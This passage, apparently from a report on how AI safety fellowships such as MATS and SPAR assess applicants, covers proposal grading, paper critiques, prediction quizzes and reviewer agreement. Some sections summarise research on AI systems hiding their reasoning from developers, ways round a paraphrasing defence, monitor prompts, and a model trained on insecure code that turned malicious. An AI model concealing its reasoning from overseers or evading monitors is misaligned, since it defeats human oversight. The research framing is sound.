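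The same cohort also provides some evidence that people can learn this kind of writing quickly. At the start of the programme, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. Of the 42 who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, 30 received funding. MATS had held workshops on theories of change and on grant applications, one led by a grantmaker from the fund. If ten weeks can make that much difference, the quality of a fellowship applicant's proposal probably depends a lot on whether anyone has taught them what such proposals look like.

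### Plan scores and mentors' ratings

MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026) compares plan scores with mentors' ratings of fellows in the three cohorts before summer 2026. The rank correlations were 0.23 among 72 fellows, 0.11 among 98, and 0.06 among 86. The correlations between plan scores and whether a fellow later published, and how much, were all between −0.04 and 0.08.

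With samples this small, a drop from 0.23 to 0.06 in the link with mentors' ratings could easily happen by chance. The numbers are therefore too weak to support the site's commentary, which emphasises that the link weakened over time and that the newest and most ambitious rubric did worst. A rough pooled estimate is about 0.13, which is only just distinguishable from zero. The rubrics also changed between cohorts, and none of these three is the 2023-24 cohort described above.

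The relationship may be this weak for several reasons. The fellows had all passed a demanding selection, so range restriction could have weakened it. Fellows choose their projects with their mentors, so the plan partly reflects the mentor's ideas. Graders and mentors also look at different things. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* (2026) lists domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment as the qualities mentors rate, and a plan gives graders little evidence about execution.

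Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect standard. MATS found that a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation across those four ratings, so a mentor who likes a fellow's work tends to rate it highly on all four. The plan grades may measure something real that mentors overlook, but one might then expect at least a small correlation with publications. MATS recommends keeping the plans because writing them is useful to fellows, but advises against using the grades in place of mentors' judgement.

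### How far expert readers agree about ideas

Better rubrics and more careful graders are of limited help if experts can't tell good ideas from bad ones before anyone tries them. The best evidence on this comes from two connected studies of language model researchers.

For their paper *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers $300 each to write a research idea within ten days, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the top five. The ideas had to be about prompting, which means changing the instructions a language model receives to get better results. Writers filled in a template with a problem, motivation, method, step-by-step experiment plan and fallback plan. On average, they spent 5.5 hours and wrote about 900 words, so the task was fairly similar to a long fellowship question.

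The study also included ideas generated by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far less capable than today's models. Another model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style so that reviewers couldn't recognise the source from the prose. 79 expert reviewers wrote 298 reviews, scoring each idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. They rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones (5.64 versus 4.84 on average) and about as good overall.

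For anyone running a fellowship, the more important result is how little the reviewers agreed. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two groups, took the ideas that one group placed in the top or bottom quarter, and checked how often the other group agreed on which end each belonged to. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% for papers submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 71.9% for papers on language models submitted to ICLR, a similar conference, in 2024.

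This is a bad result, especially as the comparison leaves out the middling ideas, which should be the hardest to agree on. It came about even though the reviewers had detailed definitions for the scores and nearly all of them had reviewed for major conferences or journals before. They also spent 32 minutes on each review, which is longer than a mentor with 200 applications can spend on each answer.

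Still, agreement about fellowship applications may well be higher. Every writer in this study had research experience, and most were PhD students, so few of the ideas were probably hopeless. Applicants vary much more, and two mentors should find it easier to agree that an answer makes no sense than on which of two sensible ideas is better. Each idea also had only two to four reviewers, so each group had only one or two people. Averaging scores from more readers would help, but most streams don't have more readers.

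Reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. SERI's ten-week limit and the points MATS gives for achievable plans look like sensible corrections for this, because they make a reader consider feasibility separately.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then had people carry out the projects. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea within that person's preferred topics. Humans wrote 19 of the ideas, and the AI system generated the other 24. Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. A new group of 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and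 code.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell far more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and these differences were statistically significant. The AI ideas went from scoring higher than the human ideas on every measure to scoring lower, although the final gap was small enough to be due to chance when each idea counts once.

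Average scores for the novelty, excitement and effectiveness of human ideas barely changed, but a fellowship needs to know which applicants' ideas are better, and the early ratings were nearly useless for that. For human ideas, the rank correlation between early and later overall scores was 0.12, and between expected and actual effectiveness it was −0.09. These figures are very imprecise because there were only 19 human ideas, and the true correlation for overall scores could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.55. The study therefore gives no support to a programme that wants to rely on ratings of ideas, though it doesn't show that such ratings are worthless.

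Part of the weakness must come from noise in the ratings. If two groups of reviewers hardly agree about an idea on the same day, a rating made before the project can't closely match one made afterwards by other people. Each project also had a different researcher, and some were presumably more skilled than others. *IdeaScientist* (2026) raises this as a general problem with testing ideas by carrying them out, which is expensive and gives results that depend on both the quality of the idea and the skill of whoever implements it.

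The reviewers' comments suggest more specific reasons. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed the method would work. One wrote that a project would be worthy of any conference if the experiments succeeded, but admitted this was "pretty hard to predict". Afterwards, almost all considered the results, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that they had overlooked in the proposals.

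Some ideas had impressed reviewers with plans that were never carried out. One AI idea proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, which a reviewer singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher given the idea replaced those people with another language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for having no human evaluation. Researchers made the same substitution in six of the 24 AI ideas and in none of the human ones. Leaving out those six didn't change the main result, so the substitution explains only a small part of the drop. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist.

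A careful reader could have caught some of this from the proposal alone, by asking who would pay for the raters or looking up the dataset. This is useful to know because applicants can now have a model draft their ideas. It is much harder to foresee that a sensible method will fail to beat the existing ones, and a reader probably shouldn't hold that against an applicant.

These studies test whether ratings of an idea predict how it turns out when somebody else carries it out. A fellowship has more need to predict how good the applicant will be, because many fellows end up on a mentor's project, as the last section described. Someone could propose a well-reasoned experiment that fails and still be an excellent researcher. The MATS comparison of plan scores with mentors' ratings comes closer to testing whether proposals predict a person's ability, but people who had already been selected wrote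 those plans with mentors' help.

Work from 2026 has mostly looked for better ways to rate ideas, without checking the ratings against results. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes an automatic novelty score whose rank correlation with experts' ratings of 93 ideas was 0.38. Even a score that matched the experts perfectly would only reproduce their opinions, which is a modest goal given how much experts disagree.

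*LitPivot* (2026) has a more practical lesson for programmes. Two experts rated ideas only on whether they were well grounded in the relevant literature and well argued from it. Their agreement rose from 0.389 to 0.804, on a scale where 1 is perfect, after three rounds of discussing cases and refining the guidelines. This took about 140 minutes in total. A fellowship whose staff read hundreds of proposals could easily spare the time for this, although mentors who each read their own applicants' answers would gain less from it. The experts didn't rate feasibility or impact, because judging those requires carrying out the research.

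## Questions that ask for a critique of published work

Critiques should be easier to mark than research proposals. A marker can check much of a critique against the paper, but has to guess how a proposed project would turn out. Still, experts often disagree about finished papers too.

### SPAR's questions about encoded reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of trouble. Encoded Reasoning, a SPAR project for spring 2026, was to study how and why models might hide their real reasoning from developers. SPAR's *Research Projects* lists Robert Krzyzanowski of Poseidon Research as the mentor. A blogger who planned to answer the project's application questions copied them into *LessWrong interpretability research*. The blogger credits the questions to the forum LessWrong, but the project description matches SPAR's word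 for word.

Applicants started from a 2023 paper by Lanham and colleagues, which defines encoded reasoning as reasoning whose written steps help the model because they carry information "in a way that is not understandable to human readers". Applicants had to explain how they would prompt a model to do this, what a successful output might look like, and why it would count as encoded reasoning. They also had to look for a way round a defence from the same paper, which is to rewrite the model's output sentence by sentence.

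To explain why an output meets the definition, a candidate must show that the text helps the model reach its answer and that people can't see how. A candidate who offers a strange-looking passage has shown only that people can't read it. They also need evidence that it helps, such as the model getting more answers right with the passage than without it. A careful candidate might question the definition too, since a specialist may understand text that baffles most readers.

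To criticise the defence, candidates have to work out what it assumes. Rewriting is a fair test only if it preserves the meaning. If it garbles the argument and the model then answers wrongly, the wrong answer doesn't show whether the original text hid anything. The next task was therefore to write a Python function that checks whether a passage means the same before and after rewriting. Applicants could use a language model for this, but then had to deal with borderline cases, such as whether "most" means the same as "nearly all". The code is fairly easy to write, but deciding what counts as the same meaning takes judgement. The last task was to write a prompt for a model that monitors for encoded reasoning, and to say whether the model would need anything beyond the prompt.

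People who know Python and have spent time prompting models have a large advantage here, although *SPAR Spring 2026* says that SPAR doesn't require research experience. SPAR's *Advice for applying* recommends answering every part of a question and explaining why a solution works as well as what it is. Each mentor shortlists by their own criteria, so it's unclear how much each part counted. The most popular SPAR project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications, so a mentor who asks this question could have that many functions to read.

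### A paper handed over the day before

The MATS fellow who joined OpenAI's stream in autumn 2026 had a much more open task. They received a paper the day before a 25-minute interview and began the interview with a short presentation on it. They thought the interview mainly tested research taste and that the first 15 minutes went very well.

Asking a candidate to present a paper reveals a lot about their judgment, even if the presentation doesn't have to include criticism. A few minutes isn't enough to cover a whole paper, so the candidate has to decide which result matters most and which doubts are worth raising. The interviewer can then ask what would follow if one of the paper's assumptions were false.

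The fellow attributes the good start to thinking hard about what the interviewer wanted from the presentation. Explaining a paper is a different skill from seeing where it is weak, though researchers do constantly have to explain work to busy colleagues. The format also favours confident speakers and people with time to prepare; the fellow spent about ten hours preparing. This is also only one successful candidate's impression, and people often don't know why an interviewer liked them.

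### Prompts about forum posts

Some MATS mentors have asked about posts instead of papers. Leo Gao set two questions on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, including one in 2022 about why a fix fails. Training them to do this risks instead producing a model that predicts what a person would believe.

The other question, also in *My SERI MATS application*, is about a post that was apparently Gao's own. The method in the post starts with a limited set of possible models, and training discards those that give wrong answers until, ideally, only the honest one remains. Gao asked what limiting the set would imply. The applicant answered that the honest model might be too complex to be in the set, in which case training would discard every model. Alternatively, a model that merely predicts human beliefs might be simple enough to be in the set and pass every question. The researchers would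 then declare it honest, which is the worse failure because nobody would notice it. This is a good answer because it follows an assumption through to specific failures.

The question about the fix presupposed that it "doesn't work", so candidates didn't have to judge that. The applicant suspected that Gao had a standard answer in mind, but instead argued that one version of the fix probably couldn't work for any problem, and invited Gao to disagree. A marker with an answer key might give this argument no points, but it shows more of how the applicant thinks than the expected answer would.

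*My reactions to "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)"*, an application answer that its writer posted online in 2026, responds to an even more open prompt, which asked applicants to describe "a recent paper or blog post that has influenced your perspective" on AI safety. The writer chose a post by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. In January, the best model managed tasks that take a person about five hours, and Cotra predicted that this would rise to about 24 hours by December. Six weeks later, a new model had already reached about 12 hours.

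The answer summarises the post well and concludes that the science of measuring AI needs much more work. It also mentions that the 12-hour estimate could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. The writer takes this range as a sign that the benchmark is running out of hard tasks, but doesn't point out that the January model was already at the bottom of it. Cotra may well have been right, but that one measurement was weak evidence for it. The prompt only asked applicants to describe an influence, and they will naturally pick something they agree with, so a programme that wants a critique should ask for one.

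### What a marker can look for

Suppose a programme gives candidates a one-page summary of an invented study. In the study, researchers asked a model 100 questions that might tempt it to lie, trained it on examples of honest answers, then asked the same questions again. It lied 27 times before training and 9 times after, so the researchers conclude that training made it more honest. A table at the bottom of the page gives the full counts.

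| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 63 | 21 |
| Lie | 27 | 9 |
| Declined to answer | 10 | 70 |

One candidate writes that the researchers tested a single model on only 100 questions, that honesty is hard to define, and that the result may not generalise. Anyone could write this about almost any paper. The complaint about sample size also doesn't matter here, because a drop from 27 to 9 would very rarely happen by chance.

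Another candidate writes that the model may have learned to decline questions rather than to be honest. It lied in 27 of the 90 answers it gave before training and in 9 of the 30 it gave afterwards, which is 30% both times. This candidate would ask both versions all 100 questions again and require them to answer each one.

A marker can first check whether the candidate has restated the study accurately. The researchers claim that the model became more honest, and their evidence is the number of lies per 100 questions. A candidate who objects that training can't solve deception in general is criticizing a claim the researchers didn't make.

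The marker can then check whether the candidate found the claim that the argument depends on. In this example, the claim is that fewer lies mean more honesty, which holds only if the model answers about as often as before. The candidate who wrote about refusals found this claim and the numbers that cast doubt on it, but the other candidate found neither.

Next, the marker can assume the criticism is correct and ask which part of the conclusion would have to change. The researchers would have to withdraw their main claim if the model only learned to decline, but they would only have to add a sentence to the introduction if honesty is hard to define.

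Finally, a good critique includes a test whose result could support either explanation. If the trained model lies roughly 27 times when it has to answer, training hardly changed its honesty. If it lies roughly 9 times, the researchers were right. Testing more models would produce more data without showing which explanation is correct.

Even the better criticism can be challenged. The trained model may have declined the easy questions and answered the most tempting ones, in which case it really did improve even though the figure stayed at 30%. Some readers would also say that a model that declines instead of lying has become more honest in the way that matters. A marker should give credit for either point.

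Experts often disagree about whether a flaw matters. For *Tampered ML* (2026), Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues used language models to plant one flaw in each of a set of experiment designs from prominent machine learning papers, typically by changing about 2% of the text. People with graduate training in the field checked 210 pairs of original and altered designs, one person per pair. They judged 44 of the flaws unreal, unimportant or debatable. In most of these cases, the checker agreed that the edit had changed the method but not that it had made the experiment clearly worse. If a programme can have a second marker for only part of a critique, it should probably be the part about whether the flaw matters.

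Ebadian and colleagues also sort the flaws into eight kinds, which could help a marker who senses a problem but can't identify it. About a fifth were confounded comparisons, where something else changed along with the thing under test. The honesty study has a measurement mismatch, because the researchers counted lies correctly but the count doesn't measure what they claim.

When AI models chose the flawed design, they often did so because it was more detailed or followed common practice. Some identified the right flaw but gave it too little weight. A human marker could easily make the same mistakes when marking a long, confident critique.

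### Famous posts, unfamiliar papers and planted errors

A famous post makes a poor prompt because other readers have already written down the objections, often in the comments underneath. A candidate who read about the main weakness can hand in the same answer as one who found it alone. This favours people who have spent years on the forums over newcomers. Knowing the arguments has some value, and a mentor could make better use of that knowledge by asking which well-known objection is weakest, though the comments may already answer that too.

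Candidates have much less to recall about a new or obscure paper. Specialists still have an advantage, and the mentor has to find the flaws without help. The paper might also have no serious flaw. If the mentor insists on one, candidates will exaggerate minor flaws, so they should be free to conclude that a result holds up.

Planting an error in a paper solves some of these problems. Nobody has already discussed the new error, and the marker knows at least one error that candidates should find. Candidates could still look up the original paper and compare it with the altered version. The *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) reduced this risk in its own tests by removing the authors' names and other identifying features, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Programmes can also keep candidates from relying on recall by inventing the whole research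 problem, as MATS did in 2026.

But it is hard to plant errors that make a good test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The AI systems caught the early versions too easily. Litvak made harder ones by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. Seven of the final 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions.

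If a programme gives a point for each planted error and takes nothing away for false alarms, a candidate's best strategy is to complain about everything. The most successful system in Litvak's test caught 71 errors but made 512 comments, and another made 704 comments to catch 66. Litvak didn't check how many of the other comments were right. Asking for the single most important flaw removes the incentive to list as many as possible. The marker also has to accept real flaws that weren't planted.

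Telling candidates that a paper contains an error makes the task easier and less like research. On a difficult subset of their pairs of designs, Ebadian and colleagues found that two AI models chose the sound design more often when told that one had a flaw, and even more often when told what kind of flaw it was. Such hints would probably help people too. But if a programme doesn't tell candidates about the error, it misleads them about a paper they may spend hours on.

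AI makes finding planted errors a much less useful take-home task. The two best systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found 77% and 81% of the errors planted in machine learning papers. Litvak's best system cost about 30 cents per paper. A live discussion, like the one in the OpenAI interview, is harder to delegate to a model.

### How well experts find flaws and agree about papers

Experienced reviewers miss most planted errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial in which 607 *BMJ* reviewers received the same three papers over time, each with nine major and five minor errors added. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors. They most often noticed biased assignment of patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported this error, compared with under 40% of those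 who didn't.

A fellowship therefore shouldn't expect newcomers to find most of the flaws in a paper, but it could still learn something from how many they find. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, reviewers of one of the *BMJ* papers found 2.58 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If all reviewers had been equally likely to spot any given error, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of at most about 1.4. So some reviewers consistently found more errors than others, which probably explains roughly half of the variation in their scores.

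The difference may not be skill, though. A reviewer in an earlier *BMJ* test wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws in a paper and offered to look for more if the editors wanted. The editors had planted eight errors in the paper, so the reviewer could score at most three, even though the review gave enough reason to reject it.

Training made little difference in the 2008 trial, whether it was face to face or self-taught. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training reviewers may slightly improve error detection. Candidates may therefore find it harder to cram for a critique than for a proposal, which would make critiques fairer to people without a coach. But the people in these studies already reviewed papers or grants, and beginners might gain more from training.

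Experts also disagree about whether a paper is good. In 2021, NeurIPS had two independent committees review 10% of its submissions. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), they disagreed on whether to accept a paper in 23% of cases. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, and the other rejected about half of those. If both had picked the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed in 35% of cases.

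A programme shouldn't mark candidates on whether they reach the right verdict on a paper, since experts wouldn't agree on a verdict for many papers. It isn't safe to compare a candidate's criticisms with one expert's list either. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) examines what the reviewers wrote about the accepted papers from that experiment. When one committee made a point about a paper, the other made exactly the same point in only one case in eight, and a similar point in about one in three. The reviewers weren't necessarily wrong, because a long paper can have a dozen real weaknesses and each reviewer may mention four. So a candidate could miss everything on the expert's list and still have written a good critique.

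Adding markers would make the marking more consistent, but only gradually. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses review scores from the ICLR conference to simulate how often two committees would disagree. For 2025, the simulated disagreement rate falls from 30% with two reviewers per committee to 24% with four. Markers could probably improve consistency more by agreeing beforehand on what counts as a serious flaw and discussing a few sample critiques, much as the two experts in *LitPivot* did for research ideas.

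## Questions that ask candidates to predict an experiment's result

Predictions are easier to mark than proposals or critiques. The programme describes an experiment that somebody has already run, the candidate predicts the result, and the marker checks the prediction against the actual result. This makes the marker's own opinions matter much less. The question also tests a useful skill, because a researcher who can foresee that an experiment will be uninformative can skip it.

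Fellowships have published almost no questions of this kind, so the evidence comes mainly from studies of how well experts and AI models predict results. The closest example is SPAR's advice that applicants who describe an experiment explain what data they expect. But nobody is likely to run the experiment before the mentor decides, so the mentor can only judge whether the expected data sound plausible.

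### Choosing the experiment

One famous result shows how hard it is to choose a good experiment for these questions. Owain Evans, who directs the nonprofit TruthfulAI, and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or praising the Nazis. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Evans said the team had asked people in a small survey to predict the result, without telling them it was surprising, and they didn't expect it.

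A programme that asked about this experiment now would mostly learn which candidates had heard of it. If it had asked before publication, it would have marked down sensible, well-informed people for being wrong. Question writers are probably drawn to surprising results, and a candidate who notices this can do well by always choosing the less obvious answer.

A programme could avoid both problems by choosing experiments from its mentors' current work before the results are in. Some would then produce unremarkable results, as real experiments often do. But the marker would have to wait for the results, and few mentors would want to send their unpublished plans to hundreds of strangers.

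Candidates can also be right for a bad reason. Suppose two candidates earn the mark for predicting that GPT-4o will misbehave. One reasons that flawed code damages a model in general, and the other that the model will learn to act like an assistant that secretly harms people. But Evans's team also trained the model on flawed code that users had asked for, say for a computer security class, and most of the misbehaviour disappeared. The second candidate's reason implies this result, while the first's implies that the misbehaviour would remain. A programme can therefore ask for a reason and then for a second prediction that depends on it, and the marker can check both predictions against the experiments' results.

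How the question asks candidates to explain their prediction also matters. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for AI forecasters that would work for people with almost no changes. The forecaster gives a middle estimate of the result, separates inferences based on similar past experiments from those based on how the method works, and states the main uncertainty. A candidate who remembers a similar paper would write a quite different answer from one who works out the result.

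The correct answer can be unclear. Evans said that training the same model on the same data several times produces different amounts of misbehaviour. A question such as "Will the model become less honest?" also needs a definition of "less honest". For *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built more than 5,000 questions about whether particular training data would make a model misbehave. They counted a "yes" only if the increase in misbehaviour was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless training causes. A programme should settle such details before it sees any answers, or markers will argue about them.

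### Scoring a probability

A programme learns more by asking for a probability than for a yes-or-no answer, because candidates who are 95% sure and 55% sure give the same yes-or-no answer. Markers usually grade probabilities with the Brier score. The marker writes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts it from the candidate's probability, and squares the difference. The final score is the average of these squares over all questions, and lower is better.

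| Confidence in the chosen answer | Cost if right | Cost if wrong | How often the candidate must be right to beat "50%" every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | more than 55% |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | more than 65% |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | more than 72.5% |

Because the error is squared, candidates minimize their expected penalty by stating their true confidence. A candidate who thinks an answer is 60% likely to be right and says so has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Claiming 80% raises it to 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

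That holds for someone who wants a good average score. A fellowship applicant wants one of a few places, which can make bluffing worthwhile. Suppose 200 applicants know nothing but claim to be certain about all ten answers. On average, about two of them will get nine or ten right and score 0.1 or less. An honest candidate who says 60% each time scores 0.16 at best, with all ten right. A programme that takes only the very lowest scores will therefore tend to pick lucky bluffers. Using the score to reject the worst forecasters would be safer, since most bluffers score very badly.

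The marker also has to know how often the answer is "yes". In Chen and colleagues' test cases, training made the model meaningfully worse only about 22% of the time. Someone who always answered "no" would be right 78% of the time without reading the questions. Someone who always answered "22%" would have a Brier score of about 0.17, so a candidate who scores 0.2 on such questions has shown no skill, despite beating 0.25. A programme can reduce this problem by using equal numbers of each outcome, and should tell candidates it has done so.

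### How many questions a quiz needs

Luck has a large effect on short quizzes. On ten yes-or-no questions, a candidate who guesses gets seven or more right 17% of the time. A candidate with some skill, who predicts each result correctly 60% of the time, gets seven or more right only 38% of the time. If 100 candidates of each kind took the quiz and the pass mark were seven, about 55 would pass, including 17 guessers. About 62 of the skilled candidates would fail.

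A quiz that passed 80% of the better forecasters and only 5% of the guessers would need roughly 150 questions. The experts in the first study below took an average of 9.1 minutes per prediction, and at that pace 150 questions would take almost 23 hours. Probabilities and numerical estimates give the marker more information than yes-or-no answers, but ten questions would still be too few to rank candidates of similar skill. A programme that asks only two or three questions is mostly testing the reasons candidates give for their predictions.

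### How well experts predict results

Many experts would struggle to predict experiment results correctly 60% of the time. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts pairs of research ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting a model to break its rules, and asked which idea had done better on a set of tests. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each of the 45 pairs, which covered five topics in language model research. About two-thirds of the researchers had published on their topic.

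The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Wen and colleagues also took the best expert on each topic, and together these five people were right 60.0% of the time. This score isn't evidence of skill, because they were picked for their scores on the same questions. The best of five people guessing independently on nine questions would get about 69% right on average.

The experts hardly agreed with each other either. Their individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people answered by tossing coins. With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could still be about 60%. They also often chose ideas that involved complicated mathematics but didn't work.

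Academics did much better in a study of human behaviour. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope had nearly 10,000 online workers press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Each worker saw one of 18 versions of the instructions, which offered different payments or other encouragement, such as a comparison with other people. The researchers told 208 academic experts the results for three versions and asked them to predict the average score for the other 15.

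The average of the experts' forecasts correlated at 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Averaging even five forecasts improved accuracy a lot, which means much of each person's error was noise. Full professors were no more accurate than assistant professors, and having more citations didn't help. Undergraduates, business students and online workers ranked the 15 versions about as well as the experts did, but predicted the actual scores less accurately.

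For a fellowship, the most useful finding is that people who accurately forecast one simple version also tended to do better on the others, especially among the non-experts. Using this kind of information, DellaVigna and Pope identified the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, who then beat the experts by 15% on forecasts that weren't used to select them. This is encouraging for programmes looking for talented people without publications, because the forecasts revealed an ability that the academics' credentials did not.

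Pressing keys is very different from AI safety research, though. DellaVigna and Pope pointed out that experts might have more of an advantage where technical or institutional details matter. Most people also have some idea of what motivates a bored worker, but few have any idea of what happens inside a language model. Even in their own field, the experts in DellaVigna and Pope (2022), *Stability of Experimental Results*, overestimated how much results would vary between demographic groups, and their forecasts of what would carry over to new conditions were not very informative.

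Experts may know when they can't predict a result. *SciPredict* (2026) tested predictions of experiments in the natural sciences, and experts were right about 20% of the time overall. But they were right on 80% of the questions they considered most feasible to predict, and on only 5% of those they considered infeasible. This is a good reason to ask candidates how confident they are in each prediction. If two candidates each get five out of ten right, the one who could tell which five were likely to be right is much more useful to a research team.

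### How well models predict results

Wen and colleagues also built a forecaster by training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and letting it search for papers. It was right on 29 of the experts' 45 pairs (64.4%), seven more than the experts' majority vote. Chance could explain a gap that small. The forecaster was also right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs, which is much stronger evidence of skill, but no experts attempted that set.

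The forecaster was right on 63.6% of 33 comparisons from unpublished projects. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Wen and colleagues reported that ordinary models without this training did no better than guessing. However, each model saw every pair twice, with the ideas in a different order, and got the point only if it was right both times. A model that guessed separately each time would have scored 25%, so GPT-4.1's score of about 52% probably reflects some ability.

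More recent models can predict the results of ordinary machine learning experiments reasonably well without special training. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), two models picked the better of two solutions 61.5% and 58.8% of the time over 18,438 comparisons. Always picking the more complex solution worked only 50.8% of the time.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to predict how much a proposed change would improve or worsen a machine learning system. The analysis covered 269 changes to systems from eight past data science competitions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and the worst 69%. But Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the results, and all five models underestimated large effects.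 A question that asks how large an effect will be is therefore harder for a model than one that asks only about its direction.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models could predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from attempts to solve AI research problems, given the earlier results in the same attempt. The most accurate models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy possible, which is limited because the same experiment can give a different score when it is rerun.

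Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Jaffe and Sherburn asked people to make the same predictions. But Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with 24 experts at choosing which experiments to run, with the same AI system writing the code for everyone. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempt on each problem in less than half the computing time, although the estimate is imprecise. A model that chooses experiments this well probably predicts their results fairly well too.

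Models do worse on the questions closest to AI safety. Chen and colleagues asked leading models whether certain training data would make another model misbehave. Half the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time. A forecasting method that combined one model's ratings of the data with past results reached 69.7%. Chen and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know whether a good candidate would do better than the leading models.

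### When a model predicts better than the marker

A mentor can mark a prediction fairly without being good at predicting, because the result shows whether it was right. Marking the reasons is harder. Wen and colleagues recruited experts who wrote a reason for every answer, and the experts' majority answer was still wrong on more than half of the pairs. A mentor with similar judgement could easily find a bad explanation convincing. It would be safer to give credit only for reasons that lead to a further prediction, as in the example of the flawed code, and to check that prediction too.

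A programme can also give its questions to several models before candidates see them. If every model gets a question right, a candidate who answers it correctly at home has shown very little, since anyone can ask a model. Doing better than the models over many questions is impressive. But a programme that keeps only the questions models get wrong will end up with many whose results were flukes or surprises, which no candidate could have predicted by reasoning.

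Better models also make a fellow's skill at predicting results less valuable to a mentor. A fellow who can ask a model which of two changes will help doesn't need to be good at guessing, at least for routine experiments. They still need to decide whether to believe a result, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that experts did this better than models. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

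A programme could show candidates one run in which a new method scored 71 and the old one 69, then ask for the probability that the new method would win again if both were run again. A good candidate would want to know how much the scores usually vary between runs. The programme could run both methods 20 times beforehand to give the marker a reliable answer to compare with.

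## The MATS research taste test of 2026

In summer 2026, MATS gave 394 applicants an invented research problem, the "nanobot scenario", and scored their answers. It then published a comparison of the scores with mentors' decisions, something programmes rarely do.

MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes the test as a structured exercise in which applicants evaluate a hypothetical research direction. Applicants received a score for each of the test's two parts, a final score, and one of four grades, from "Below expectations" to "Exceeds expectations". Only applicants who had reached the last stage of the empirical track took the test, and each stream decided whether to use it. About half of the 791 people in that stage took it.

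By autumn, a test of this kind had become a standard part of the empirical track's second stage. The autumn 2026 fellow who joined OpenAI's stream spent about 90 minutes on it, mostly forming hypotheses about a fictional AI-related scenario and deciding which follow-ups to prioritise. The fellow thought it tested whether candidates could reason well without being overconfident or overweighting irrelevant details. Candidates seemed able to do little to prepare.

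For winter 2027, MATS tells empirical applicants to expect "one or two" assessments, so some may not take both the taste test and the coding assessment. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. All applicants also take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning with the first form.

### Why the problem is fictional

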